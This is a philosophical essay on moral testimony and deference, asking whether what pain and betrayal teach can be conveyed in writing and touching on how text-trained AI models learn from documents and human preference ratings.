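# Moral testimony and whether what emotions teach can be passed on in words

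## The question, the terms and two examples

Moral testimony is telling someone, in speech or writing, that something is right, wrong, good or bad. People learn most of what they know about geography, medicine and history from others, and hardly anyone objects. Many philosophers think morality is harder to learn this way, and part of their worry concerns emotion. People seem to learn something about harm when they get hurt, and about trust when a friend breaks it, but it is unclear how much of this they can pass on in writing. If they can pass on all of it, a careful reader who has never had the feeling could learn it too, and so perhaps could an AI model that has learned mostly from text. If they can't pass on some of it, it remains to ask which part, and whether that part was moral knowledge at all.

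Two invented readers illustrate the question. Agnes is one of the very few people born unable to feel physical pain. She reads a shelf of candid, well-written accounts by burn patients. The patients describe the accident, the weeks in hospital, the daily change of dressings (several call it worse than the fire) and how they still flinch at a hot pan years later.

Martin has felt plenty of pain, but nobody has ever betrayed him. His friend Joan writes that she told a colleague about a miscarriage in confidence, and within a week a third person offered her condolences in the lift. Joan has gone back over every conversation she had with that colleague, and she now tells people at work nothing.

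Agnes lacks a sensation altogether, whereas Martin has only missed a kind of event, and he has felt things similar to what Joan felt, since friends have let him down and he knows embarrassment. Joan can also describe the structure of betrayal, which hurts only someone who understands that there was a secret, a promise and a breach. A burn hurts even an infant who understands nothing about it. One might therefore expect writing to convey more of Joan's lesson than of the patients', though that is only a guess at this stage.

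### Being told and taking someone's word

Philosophers use "testimony" for more than statements in court. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, it covers any case of one person telling something to another, so the patients' books and Joan's letter both count. Deference is narrower. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, defines it as forming and sustaining a belief on the basis of someone's believing it. Suppose Joan writes that her colleague did wrong, and Martin comes to see why, so that he would go on thinking it even if Joan changed her mind. Martin has not deferred, because although Joan's word prompted his belief, it no longer sustains it. Howell also excludes deferring only in action, as when he wears the shirt his wife picks without forming any view on whether it looks good.

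Pure moral deference means forming a moral belief solely because someone else says so, without the reasons. To many people it seems odd. Howell imagines Google Morals, a phone app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions, and he finds it a bad way to get moral beliefs even if moral experts exist. Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony*, compares two cases. A friend tells a man on holiday that the stadium is on 21st street, and he heads there. She then tells him that watching boxing is morally wrong, and he goes back to his hotel. Only his second response seems odd. Philosophers disagree about whether this oddness marks a real fault and, if so, what the fault is. Julia Driver appeals to autonomy and Alison Hills to understanding, while Sarah McGrath sees the oddness as some evidence against objective moral facts. Hills sets out the options in *Moral Testimony* (2013).

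Fletcher draws two easily confused distinctions to isolate the odd cases. The first concerns what the speaker says. Testimony has impure moral content when the speaker states a morally relevant fact, either alone or as the ground for a moral claim, as in "animals raised in cages experience pain". It has pure moral content when the speaker makes a moral claim without giving a ground, as in "stealing is wrong".

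Fletcher also distinguishes between direct and indirect reliance on testimony. Suppose a friend says "my cousin did something immoral" and is interrupted before saying more. If the hearer knows nothing else about the cousin or the friend's moral outlook, and believes the claim anyway, she relies on the testimony directly. When she relies on testimony indirectly, she does some of the reasoning herself. Suppose two people agree that if fish feel pain when caught, then eating them is wrong, and one of them is an expert on animal pain. When the expert says "eating fish is wrong", the other can infer that fish feel pain and then draw the moral conclusion for herself. The expert's testimony is pure, but nothing seems wrong with relying on it in this way. Fletcher concludes that the puzzling cases are both pure and direct, and Wodak (2021), in *Approving on the Basis of Moral and Aesthetic Testimony*,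 also keeps to cases of this kind.

The examples of Agnes and Martin mostly don't involve moral deference. The patients write that the dressings hurt, that they could not sleep and that they lost a year, not that burning people is wrong. If Agnes concludes that a factory owner who left a steam valve unguarded did something terrible, she has reasoned from reported facts. A person could therefore see nothing wrong with moral deference and still doubt that Agnes has learned everything the patients know, or object to moral deference and think that she has.

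One step in Agnes's reasoning is less ordinary, though. Most readers of the burn accounts don't need to be told that severe pain is bad, but Agnes might. Howell grades moral deference by how deep it goes. A person may take an expert's word on an empirical matter, such as whether an animal can suffer. He may ask his priest how to weigh honesty against honouring his parents, when he already holds both values. Or he may take from the priest a new value that does not follow from any he already held. Howell calls this last case foundational deference and finds it the most troubling. Agnes can infer that pain is bad from the way patients beg for it to stop, which would make her belief indirect. If she simply accepts it because everyone says so, her deference is foundational.

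Joan's letter raises a different difficulty. Fletcher restricts his distinction to thin moral words such as "wrong" and "good". He leaves out thick ones such as "cruel" and "kind" because philosophers dispute whether their descriptive meaning can be separated from their evaluative meaning. "Betrayed" looks like a thick word, since Joan's "she betrayed me" both reports a broken promise and condemns it. Accounts of harm and trust are full of such words, so it will often be unclear whether the testimony in real documents is pure or impure.

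### Acquaintance and description

The standard vocabulary for what Agnes lacks comes from Bertrand Russell's *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). A person is acquainted with whatever she is directly aware of, without inferring it or relying on any truths about it. Russell's example is the colour of his table. If someone remarks that it is brown, or rather dark, Russell learns truths about the colour, but he knows the colour itself no better than he did when he saw it. He holds that people are also acquainted with their own pleasures and pains.

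To know a thing by description is to know that exactly one thing fits a phrase of the form "the so-and-so". A reader of history who never met Bismarck can know him as the first Chancellor of the German Empire and learn a great deal about him. Agnes can know the pain of a dressing change as "the sensation that makes these patients beg the nurse to stop". She can learn what causes it, how long it lasts and which drugs dull it. But she cannot pick out any feeling of her own and say that *this* is the kind of thing the patients mean. Russell calls knowledge with this gap "merely descriptive".

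Agnes differs less from other readers than she may seem to. On Russell's view, nobody is acquainted with another person's mind, so even the patient in the next bed knows his neighbour's pain by description. His advantage over Agnes is that he has felt pain himself and can use that experience to fill in the description.

Russell also held that a person can understand a proposition only if she has acquaintance with everything that makes it up. Agnes may still meet this requirement, because Russell counted general ideas among the things people have acquaintance with, and she can draw on related experiences. She has felt nausea, exhaustion, grief and panic, and she knows what it is to want something to stop. Russell thought the chief importance of description was that it takes people beyond "the limits of our private experience". It is harder to say how far description can take someone who lacks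 a whole kind of experience. Later philosophers speak of what-it-is-like knowledge, meaning knowledge of how an experience feels to the person who has it. Agnes's case closely resembles Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a colour scientist who has never seen colour.

### What a feeling may supply

"Affect" means felt emotions, such as fear, guilt and sympathy, and other states that feel good or bad, such as physical pain. Affect-based moral knowledge is moral knowledge a person has because of what she has felt. Philosophers disagree about whether there is any, and how much, and they divide partly by whether they accept sentimentalism, the family of views on which moral judgements, moral facts or moral knowledge depend on emotions.

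The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) introduces these views with a story from the primatologist Frans de Waal. A handyman, J., spent a whole day fitting a skylight for a neighbour he barely knew, work that would normally have cost over 600 euros. The neighbour and his wife ate lunch without offering him any. A few days later the neighbour suggested they take a diving course together, which cost about 150 euros. J. saw a chance for the favour to be returned and said he would love to go but did not have the money. The neighbour went alone.

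Most readers feel something against the neighbour and also think he behaved wrongly, and sentimentalists give the feeling the more basic role. They differ over what that role is. Some claim that feelings explain why people make moral judgements, some that the judgements consist of feelings, some that moral facts have to do with feelings, and some that feelings are central to justifying or understanding moral claims. These positions are logically independent. For example, someone who thinks Joan learned about trust by feeling betrayed need not think that her feeling made the betrayal wrong.

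The skylight story also annoys people who only read it and have never met anyone involved. They come to it already able to be annoyed by ingratitude. Stirring a feeling in people who can already feel it is different from conveying what the feeling teaches to people who can't.

The feeling could have taught at least four things, and many disputes in this area come from treating them as one. A feeling may supply the verdict that something was wrong, reveal the reasons that support that verdict, give acquaintance with what the harm is like, and leave behind a tendency to care and to act.

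Agnes can easily learn the verdict from text. She can learn most of the reasons too. She can cite the lost sleep, the scars and the dread of the next morning's dressing, and she can work out that a nurse who tears off a bandage to save time does wrong. But text doesn't seem to give her acquaintance with the pain, and without it she may miss part of the reasons. "It hurts" is surely among the reasons why burning people is wrong, and Agnes can repeat those words but knows what they mean only by description. How much that matters depends on whether the feel of the pain is itself a reason, or whether the facts about what pain does to people are reason enough.

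Whether Agnes cares about burn patients is a separate question. She may finish the shelf and give a month's salary to a burns unit. A torturer who has been burned himself may know exactly what it feels like and still go on torturing people. So acquaintance does not guarantee care and is not obviously necessary for it. The French philosopher Sophie de Grouchy thought in 1798 that privileged people who skip the "school of pain and adversity" will lack compassion. That is a causal claim, which evidence could support or refute.

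Martin probably misses something different, the tendency to act on what he has learned. He gets the verdict and a full set of reasons from Joan's letter, and he can partly imagine how she felt by recalling times when friends disappointed him. But Joan has also changed. She hesitates before confiding in anyone, and she notices when a colleague passes on somebody else's news. Martin may believe every word she wrote, explain perfectly well why secrets deserve keeping, and still tell his own secrets to the next friendly person at work.

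Howell argues that a person who defers to someone she trusts may know that helping the needy is right and still feel no pull to help. Hills answers that the same can happen to someone who sees for herself that helping is right but does not care much. If Hills is correct, a gap between knowing and caring does not by itself show that anything went wrong with the testimony.

### How a model learns from text

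A text-trained model is an AI system whose abilities come mainly from learning to predict written language. Its developers start with a network of adjustable numbers, usually many billions, and an enormous stock of documents split into tokens, which are words and parts of words. Given the opening of a document, the network produces a probability for each token that might come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token the writer used and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. *The persona selection model*, a February 2026 post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, likens the result of this stage, called pretraining, to an extremely sophisticated autocomplete. Nobody enters a definition of betrayal, but if Joan's letter were among the documents, a network would predict its last lines better if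 its numbers somehow reflected what people tend to do after a colleague repeats their secret.

No leading model now learns only in this way. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), published for Claude Opus 5, lists more than ten trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and preference data for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for better answers. The September 2026 system card for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes further training after pretraining, meant to align their behaviour with a written statement of values. Anthropic also employs crowd workers to judge which of a model's answers is better, a task it calls preference selection.

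A model trained on text alone is therefore a useful simplification. Photographs of burns add what an injury looks like, but not how it feels. Human ratings are a bigger complication. Most raters have felt pain, and many will have been let down by a friend, so their choices may carry some trace of those feelings into the model. But unless a rater adds an explanation, the model receives a preference for one answer over another without the reasons for it. When the answers differ on a moral point, that preference comes close to testimony with pure moral content.

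## Whether a moral verdict can be known on another person's word

It seems sensible for Fletcher's holidaymaker to trust his friend about the stadium, but odd for him to trust her about boxing. The Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath described a similar contrast in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. A driver is inclined to turn right but turns left on his wife's word, because she has a better sense of direction. Another man looks at all the available information about factory farming and thinks that eating animals is fine, but his wife tells him it is immoral, so he believes her and gives up meat. When people ask why he is a vegetarian, he can only answer that his wife told him eating animals is immoral.

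Deference on non-moral matters can seem odd to McGrath, as when someone looks out of a window with a friend and takes her word for the weather. Moral deference can seem normal, as when someone who is exhausted, or who has a stake in a quarrel, lets another person judge who is being unfair. Moral deference needs explaining when a person has the facts and no special reason to distrust himself, but still lets somebody else's moral judgement replace his own.

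### McGrath's puzzle

Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's opinions or feelings. McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, argues that the oddness of moral deference poses a problem for this view. If there are moral facts, and they are neither so plain that everyone knows them nor so obscure that nobody can, then some people presumably know more of them than others do. In medicine or geography, people who know less simply ask those who know more. Moral deference should therefore be just as ordinary, but it is not. McGrath favours one reply on the realist's behalf, but her main aim is to show how formidable the puzzle is.

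Only the simpler anti-realist theories can easily explain why it seems odd to accept a moral verdict on another person's word. If right and wrong depend on each person's own values, adopting a friend's moral opinion is like tasting something, finding it unpleasant and deciding to like it because she does. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, points out that emotivism, on which moral judgements merely express feelings, explains the oddness but cannot account for moral disagreement. Hills adds that a more sophisticated anti-realist, who allows talk of moral truth and moral knowledge, has to explain why people can't pass that knowledge on, just as the realist does. Denying that anyone has moral knowledge doesn't help either, because a person convinced of that should stop making moral judgements, whereas people who distrust moral testimony usually want to make up their own minds.

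The realist could also answer that nobody knows morality better than anyone else, but Julia Driver (2013), in *Moral expertise*, defends the idea of moral experts against Gilbert Ryle and others, using an analogy with expertise in a language. On her account, a person is an expert only relative to some contrast and within some domain, and much of an expert's judgement is automatic. A fluent speaker hears that a sentence is wrong without working it out, and often can't name the rule. A nurse with thirty years on a burns ward might see in the same way that a colleague's joke has humiliated a patient, yet have no special insight into the ethics of taxation. If expertise is like this, an expert may sometimes have little to offer except the verdict.

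Driver had earlier asked why people accept moral experts less readily than experts in art, when moral norms seem, if anything, more objective. She argued that a requirement to judge moral questions for oneself does not alone explain the difference, because borrowed judgements about art raise the same worry about autonomy. She concluded that people may be warier of moral experts because moral expertise is harder to achieve, and because moral norms are more binding, which makes borrowing a moral judgement more serious. Both are reasons to choose an adviser carefully, but a good adviser may still have knowledge to pass on. The seriousness of a moral decision can even be a reason to consult someone.

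### Unavailability and unusability

Robert Hopkins distinguishes two kinds of pessimism about moral testimony. Unavailability pessimists think a hearer cannot get moral knowledge from testimony. Unusability pessimists think testimony can make the knowledge available, but some further norm forbids the hearer to use it.

*Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* (Fileva 2022) gives an example in which someone could gain knowledge from another person's word but shouldn't rely on it. A journal asks two people to review a manuscript. One knows that the other is the better judge, so she would probably get the right answer by copying his verdict. She still shouldn't, because the journal asked for her judgement. If she did, her fault would be practical rather than epistemic, since she would have excellent evidence for what she wrote.

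Hopkins and Hills, two of the philosophers most closely associated with pessimism, both accept that testimony can transmit moral knowledge, as does Howell, who worries about deference and character. Hopkins thinks that unavailability accounts fail and that pessimists should rely on unusability. He proposes the norm that people must grasp for themselves the moral reasons behind a moral view. Hills argues that people should usually aim for moral understanding instead of moral knowledge.

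Hills considers and sets aside several arguments that moral knowledge is unavailable through testimony. One is that moral knowledge is know-how, like swimming, which can't be learned from a description. She grants that knowing how to be kind without being patronising may be like that. But a person also knows *that* she should be kind and not patronising, and it is hard to see why she couldn't learn this from someone else. Another argument is that knowing a moral claim requires understanding it, which in turn requires knowing the reasons for it. Hills replies that this confuses understanding a sentence with understanding why it is true. A person can understand what "that remark was unkind" means before finding out what was unkind about it.

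These replies address the claim that moral testimony never gives knowledge. They do not rule out a narrower claim, such as Paul Faulkner's, about moral knowledge that depends on feeling.

### The case for relying on moral testimony

Karen Jones gave the debate its best-known example of a case where deferring seems right. Peter had lived for two years in a cooperative house that admitted new members only by unanimous vote. Women in the house had blocked several men as sexist. Peter opposed sexism but was bad at recognising it. He could spot gross cases and sometimes see a subtler one once somebody explained it, but he could not then recognise the next one by himself. When he couldn't see the women's reasons, he did not take their word. He decided that the votes were unjust and moved out.

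Jones (1999), in *Second-Hand Moral Knowledge*, thinks he should have believed the women. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Peter has good reason to think that the women recognise sexism better than he does.
2. A person with such a reason should accept the better judge's verdict, even where he cannot see the grounds for it.
3. "These men are sexist" is a moral verdict, since sexism is *unjustified* differential treatment.
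4. So Peter should accept a moral verdict on someone else's word.

If the women know that the men are sexist, he thereby comes to know it too.

Wiland (1999), in a review of *Second-Hand Moral Knowledge*, doubts that Peter would be relying on anyone else's moral judgment. Peter might accept only the nonmoral fact that an applicant had treated men and women differently, and then apply his own principle that such treatment is normally wrong. Jones answers that almost all norms of social interaction differ by gender, so the fact of different treatment does little to show that the applicant did something wrong. She seems right, because Peter may have noticed every difference in how the applicant spoke to the women without recognizing which ones were demeaning.

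Wiland also thinks that advice about what to do matters more than testimony about what is true, because morality is practical and Peter might have believed the women and moved out anyway. In Jones's account, however, Peter left to avoid taking part in unjust decisions, a reason he would not have had if he had believed them. She adds that good advice usually requires knowing a person well, so it passes mainly between people who are close, whereas testimony does not require closeness. This matters for written accounts because most writers have never met their readers.

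However, Peter already believed that sexism is wrong and needed help only in applying the word. He adopts no new value, so his deference is not foundational in Howell's sense.

Sliwa uses more ordinary cases to argue that there is no general fault in accepting a moral belief on someone's word. A couple wonder whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents for more money towards their wedding. A journalist leaving for a conflict zone cannot decide whether not telling her family where she is going would amount to lying to them. A schoolgirl can't tell whether her friends are teasing a new girl or bullying her. They each ask a trusted friend and accept the answer, and nobody finds this disturbing, even though taking moral advice often means accepting a moral belision on the adviser's word. Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, likewise treats everyday moral advice as evidence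 that deference can be warranted.

A pessimist might reply that these people are really asking for facts. Fletcher says this about a similar case where a man asks his mother whether to lend rent money to a friend addicted to heroin. She tells him not to until the friend has got his life together. The son may be relying on her only indirectly, taking her answer as evidence about whether a loan would keep the friend from facing his addiction. Sliwa therefore stipulates that the couple already know the parents would gladly pay. They can still wonder whether it is reasonable to ask.

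Hills replies instead that someone who takes advice scrutinizes it and uses it to guide her own reflection, whereas someone who takes testimony just believes what she hears. Sliwa answers that a person may ask for advice precisely because she distrusts her own reflection. The couple would save money if the request were fair, so if they keep thinking after the friend has said no, they may persuade themselves that it is. Ordinary testimony also involves some scrutiny. A patient whose doctor recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache should not simply believe him, however reliable he has been. So the amount of reflection does not distinguish advice from testimony.

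Sliwa argues that when relying on moral testimony does seem wrong, something else explains why. Sam sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether saving her is worth ruining his suit. His ignorance is appalling, but given that ignorance, phoning is the best thing he can do. Eleanor becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong because a friend says so. The question is controversial, so another equally sensible friend might have told her the opposite. Believing one expert about a supposed Monet would be just as rash if the others were divided. Other people consult their mothers about every decision, and their fault is wanting someone to blame.

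Fileva thinks this diagnosis leaves Sliwa with a dilemma. Deferring about an obvious question reveals a defect in the person who asks, and deferring about a controversial one is unreliable, so it is unclear when deference would be acceptable. But many moral questions fall between the two, including those about the wedding, the journalist's trip and the teasing. They are hard for the people involved, though they aren't long-standing disputes among thoughtful people.

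Fileva's other objection is harder to answer. People let a friend work out the tip just for convenience, but that does not seem a good enough reason to let her work out whether they are treating someone badly. Fileva concludes that there is a presumption against moral deference, which good reasons can overturn. Sliwa's couple have such a reason because their own interests may bias them, and Peter has a good reason too. A moderate pessimist can therefore accept most of the optimists' examples.

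In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues that people sometimes have a duty to defer to someone else's moral judgement. He holds that people are morally required to minimise their risk of acting wrongly, at least when other things are equal. If a person can lower that risk by relying on a better judge, she ought to defer, and Enoch thinks it can be admirable of her. The argument is strongest when a great deal depends on the answer, as when someone must decide whether a war is just.

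Reisner and Van Weelden (2015), in *Moral Reasons for Moral Beliefs*, make a similar point with an example. Gillian is shipwrecked on an island at war and keeps facing moral decisions that she has no time to think through, beginning with whether to harpoon a stranger who may be harmless. She can carry a device that shows her the relevant belief of a moral expert, defined as someone whose moral beliefs are much more likely to be true than other people's. Or she can take a pill that speeds up her own reasoning, so that she immediately reaches the conclusions she would have reached with plenty of time. A pessimist should prefer the pill, because it involves no deference. Yet if Gillian takes the pill, she knowingly accepts a greater chance of killing someone she should have spared.

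Pessimists can dispute the phrase "other things equal". If a person loses something of moral value by deferring, such as understanding, then other things are not equal, and she has to weigh that loss against the risk. The risk surely matters more in the case of a harpoon, but it might not for a small question about manners. Gillian is also certain who the expert is, which real people rarely are.

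In *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, Paddy Jane McShane (2019) defends what she calls the No Difference Thesis, that moral and non-moral testimony in principle transmit justification in the same way. She claims that every major theory of testimony supports it. These theories fall roughly into two groups. Reductionists hold that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if she has independent grounds for thinking him reliable. Non-reductionists hold that a speaker's word is itself a reason to believe, so the hearer may accept it unless she has reason for doubt. Some non-reductionists explain this by comparing telling to promising, since the speaker gives his assurance and takes responsibility for the truth of what he says.

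None of these conditions restricts the subject of the testimony. Martin could have grounds for thinking that Joan is a reliable judge of how friends should behave, he could have no reason to doubt her, and she could give him her assurance. So anyone who thinks that moral testimony cannot transmit knowledge has to find something about morality that prevents it. McShane examines five attempts to do this and rejects them all. Her thesis does allow that moral testimony may fail more often in practice than other testimony, because people disagree a good deal about morality and disagreement is a reason for doubt on any of these theories.

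### Deferring because one lacks the experience

Laurence Thomas (1992) treats a lack of feeling as a reason to defer, whereas most pessimists who mention feeling see its absence as a flaw in deference. He argues that oppression shapes people's emotional lives in ways that outsiders have not experienced and cannot imagine, however well they mean. An outsider who relies on his own sense of how bad an insult or a threat must be will therefore tend to misjudge it, and he owes deference to the people who have lived with such treatment.

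Pearlman and Williams (2022), in *Why You Ought to Defer*, defend a related duty to defer, which other considerations can override. They think a restaurant owner has this duty when a nonbinary person tells him that the mermaid or alien on his all-gender toilet sign is harmful, however well he meant it, and that he should take it down. They also separate believing from acting. A man can stop remarking on his female colleagues' appearance because a colleague told him to, even if he privately doubts that the remarks are wrong, and Pearlman and Williams think he may owe her that.

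They confine their argument to impure deference, where the speaker has relevant non-moral information that the hearer lacks. What it is like to be on the receiving end could count as such information. If so, the restaurant owner may be deferring partly about an experience, and not only about right and wrong. The two are hard to separate here because "harmful", like Joan's "betrayed", both describes and condemns.

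If Thomas is right, a community relies heavily on feeling to discover that some treatment is wrong, but not everyone needs the feeling to know that it is wrong. Sliwa compares people who are ignorant of basic moral truths with someone who is severely colour-blind and relies on others for judgements of colour. The comparison also suits Thomas's outsider. A colour-blind man can know on his wife's word that his tie is green, though he will never see the green. Similarly, Agnes, who has never felt pain, can learn from burn patients that a rushed dressing change is cruel, and by Thomas's argument she has more reason than most people to believe them.

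However, Sliwa gives two reasons for asking someone else, and they can favor different people. If the worry is bias, it is best to ask someone with no stake in the matter; McGrath mentions Montaigne's suggestion of grabbing a passing stranger. If the worry is lack of skill, it is best to ask someone with practice. Sliwa thinks that learning to see unfairness may be like learning to read X-rays, and that a person with many siblings may have had more practice at it than an only child. A victim like Joan has both experience and a stake, so she may see at once what her colleague did, or she may be so hurt that she takes an accident for a betrayal. Sliwa accepts that background guarantees nothing, and that a woman may see sexism where there is none. Victims' experience gives outsiders a strong reason to listen to them, but outsiders may still have to compare one victim's account with another's.

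### Finding a reliable adviser

All these arguments assume that a hearer can tell whose moral judgement to trust. McGrath doubts that this is easy, arguing in a passage Sliwa quotes that people can test other kinds of judgement against the facts but have no comparably independent access to moral facts. To check whether someone answers difficult moral questions correctly, a hearer has to work out the answers by her own moral reasoning, which is what she hoped to improve on.

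Sliwa replies that nobody tests a doctor by asking her controversial medical questions, since nobody yet knows the answers. This reply is a little hasty, because a patient without medical skill can still tell whether his headache went away, and it is hard to think of a comparable check in morality.

Her other replies are stronger. If people need an independent check before they can trust anyone else's moral judgement, they also need one before they can trust their own, and they have neither. McGrath's worry might support scepticism about all moral judgement, but it gives no reason to prefer one's own. People also rely on testimony without hesitation in some other areas where they have no independent check. Someone checking whether a witness has good eyesight has to use her own eyes, and someone checking a mathematician's proof has to use her own mathematical reasoning.

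The task may also be smaller than the word "expert" suggests. As Hills notes, the hearer only needs someone who is right about this moral question, not about every one. He may have seen her judge well before, know that she has thought about the matter, or have a recommendation from someone he trusts. Peter is in an even better position, because in some earlier cases the women explained their verdicts and he came to see that they were right. He can rely on that record in cases where he can't see this for himself. He needs some moral judgement of his own to build the record, but it doesn't have to be as good as theirs, much as a beginner at chess can tell who keeps beating him. Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, also rejects the argument that there are no moral experts because nobody can clearly identify them, though he denies that philosophers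 are such experts.

A track record of this kind helps only if the hearer can recognise good judgement in at least some cases, and it helps least where advisers with equally good records disagree. Moral expertise may also be rarer than the optimists assume. Davia and Palmira (2015), in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, argue that moral deference seems odd because it means deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to judge than oneself. This explanation fits McGrath's example of the two people at the window and probably many arguments between friends about meat or war, but it does not fit Peter's case.

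### What is settled about verdicts

Optimists think a person can know that something is wrong because someone else told her, and they have the stronger argument. Nobody has found a convincing general reason why a hearer can't gain moral knowledge from a speaker who has it, provided that such knowledge exists and the hearer has good reason to trust the speaker on that question. McGrath thinks testimony can give moral knowledge, despite having raised the puzzle, and the leading pessimists agree. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether people should rely on such knowledge, how often, and what they lose if they do. For instance, Covaci's *Against Moral Deference* (2019) grants for the sake of argument that testimony gives moral knowledge, and objects only to deferring repeatedly, because it leaves people without practice in deliberating for themselves.

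Verdicts can also be passed on in writing, though a reader is in a weaker position than a friend who can question the speaker. Sliwa notes that a hearer can ask "What makes you think so?" to find out whether the speaker has understood the question or is only joking. Agnes can't ask a book that, but she can compare the patients' accounts, and if twenty of them independently call the same treatment cruel, she has good reason to believe it. Where the books disagree, she is in Eleanor's position and has to weigh the reasons for herself.

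## Understanding and feeling as what deference leaves out

Suppose that eating meat is wrong, and that Eleanor knows this because a reliable friend told her. Many people still feel that she lacks something, and philosophers who accept that testimony gives moral knowledge have to explain what she lacks. The most popular answer is that she doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong. Another is that she probably feels nothing about it.

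### Hills on moral understanding

Hills defines moral understanding by what a person can do. Suppose a nurse rips off a burn patient's dressing because she wants to start her break. Someone who understands why this was wrong believes that it was, believes that the reason is the needless pain, and in suitable circumstances can do six things:

1. follow another person's explanation of why the nurse did wrong;
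2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude that the nurse did wrong, or probably did, from the fact that she caused needless pain;
4. draw the right conclusion in a similar case, such as that of a dentist who is running late and starts drilling before the anaesthetic works;
5. give the right reason when she hears that the nurse did wrong;
6. give the right reason when she hears that the dentist did wrong.

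The abilities that involve the dentist most clearly separate understanding from knowledge. A man whose sister told him that the nurse did wrong, and that the needless pain was the reason, might know both things and still have no idea what to think about the dentist. Peter, in the cooperative house, was a little like this man.

Because understanding consists largely of abilities, Hills compares it to know-how. Like other know-how, it takes practice, so testimony does not usually confer it. Teachers can still help. In *Moral testimony: transmission versus propagation*, Hills (2019) distinguishes transmission, which passes on second-hand knowledge, from propagation, which is teaching that gives the learner first-hand knowledge.

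Understanding is useful because it lets a person judge new cases correctly when there is nobody to ask. Hills also thinks that morally worthy action requires it. In her sense, an action has moral worth if a person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one from duty and the other because honesty is good for business, and held that only the first one's action has moral worth. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody told him it was right. His motives may be good, but he isn't responding to what makes honest dealing right.

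Her best-known example, from *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), is more extreme. Ron sees nothing generally wrong with killing people. He wants to kill Tamara but spares her because his rabbi, whom he trusts, says that killing her would be wrong. Ron does the right thing, and he may sincerely want to avoid doing wrong. But killing her would presumably be wrong because of something about Tamara, such as that she has a life of her own to lose, and this plays no part in his decision. He couldn't explain the verdict to anyone. If he fell out with Tamara's brother, he would have to consult the rabbi again or apply the ruling mechanically. On Hills's account, his action is right but has no moral worth.

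The example is persuasive, but partly because Ron is frightening even before he speaks to the rabbi. As in Sliwa's example of the drowning child, the person's ignorance is more disturbing than the fact that he asks for advice. Sliwa's engaged couple would be a fairer test if they decided not to ask for money because their friend said it would be unfair. They would deserve somewhat more credit if they had seen the unfairness themselves, but hardly anyone would say their restraint was worth nothing. Hills seems right that deference reduces an action's moral worth, but usually by much less than Ron's case suggests.

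Julia Markovits denies that deference has to involve any loss. She argues that what a person ought to do depends on the evidence that person has, and that a patient who takes a medicine on a doctor's advice has a good reason to take it. If the patient acts on that reason with decent motives, he does the right thing for the right reason. Hills replies that this blurs the difference between the doctor, who responds to evidence about the drug, and the patient, who responds to the doctor. She thinks there is a similar difference between a moral adviser and the person who follows the advice.

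Ron may still have been right to listen to his rabbi. A temperate person stops after one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop there may do better not to drink at all. In the same way, Hills thinks that some people should exercise their moral judgement to improve it, while others had better find someone reliable and do as that person says. On her view, deferring is typically less than ideal but sometimes acceptable.

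### Whether deferring gets in the way

Even if testimony gives knowledge without understanding, Eleanor would not necessarily understand more by ignoring her friend. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a blog post replying to Hills, grants that moral understanding matters in ways that knowledge alone does not, but finds no argument that people gain understanding by disregarding reliable testimony. McShane (2018), in *Moral Testimony and Moral Understanding*, also denies that depending on testimony conflicts with the ideal of having and using moral understanding. Eleanor can believe her friend today and spend the next month working out why the friend is right. Pupils do something similar when they look up an answer at the back of a mathematics book and then try to derive it. Finding the reason for a known verdict is also one of the abilities Hills lists.

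Hills can answer that the ideal includes using one's own understanding to reach the verdict, which Eleanor can no longer do once she has accepted her friend's. Hills argues that it can be rational to aim at this even if it means giving up some knowledge. That seems plausible when nothing urgent depends on the question, but much less so in Ron's case. Her answer also concerns how Eleanor reached her belief, so it does not show that Eleanor will understand any less by the end of the month.

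Boyd goes further in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, arguing that testimony can itself be a source of moral understanding. He points out that no hearer is entirely passive, since she must use concepts and beliefs she already has even to grasp what a speaker means. He calls testimony cooperative when these contribute significantly to the explanation and justification, and predominantly deferential when they contribute little.

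In one of Boyd's examples, Sarah knows that she mustn't hit her sister, because hitting hurts, but she has never thought about her brother's pain. She hits him to get a toy, and her mother tells her that this is just as wrong as hitting her sister. Sarah already knows the reason, so she understands why it applies to her brother too. In another example, Sascha thinks it is wrong to eat intelligent animals but orders cuttlefish, and his sister tells him that he shouldn't, because cuttlefish are really smart. Boyd contrasts both cases with that of a logic student whose professor suggests trying a different method of proof. The hint causes the student to understand the theorem, and she would still understand it if she stopped trusting the professor, whereas Boyd claims that Sarah would lose her understanding if she stopped trusting her mother.

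She probably would not. Once Sarah has noticed that her brother cries when she hits him, she hardly needs her mother's authority. As Fileva argues, a belief that rests on sufficient understanding no longer rests on someone's word. The cuttlefish example has another weakness, because Sascha's sister gives him a non-moral fact as her reason, and pessimists never objected to relying on other people for non-moral facts.

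Whether or not testimony counts as the source, Boyd describes how a sentence or two can help a prepared hearer understand something new. Joan's letter could do this for Martin, because he already knows why it is bad when friends let each other down and can relate the repeated secret to those reasons. A reader with fewer such reasons would get less from the same letter and might accept every explanation in it on trust. In a case Boyd takes from Andreas Mogensen, Danielle takes a friend's word both that a war is unjust and for why it is. She can now recite the reasons, but she seems to depend on her friend as much as before.

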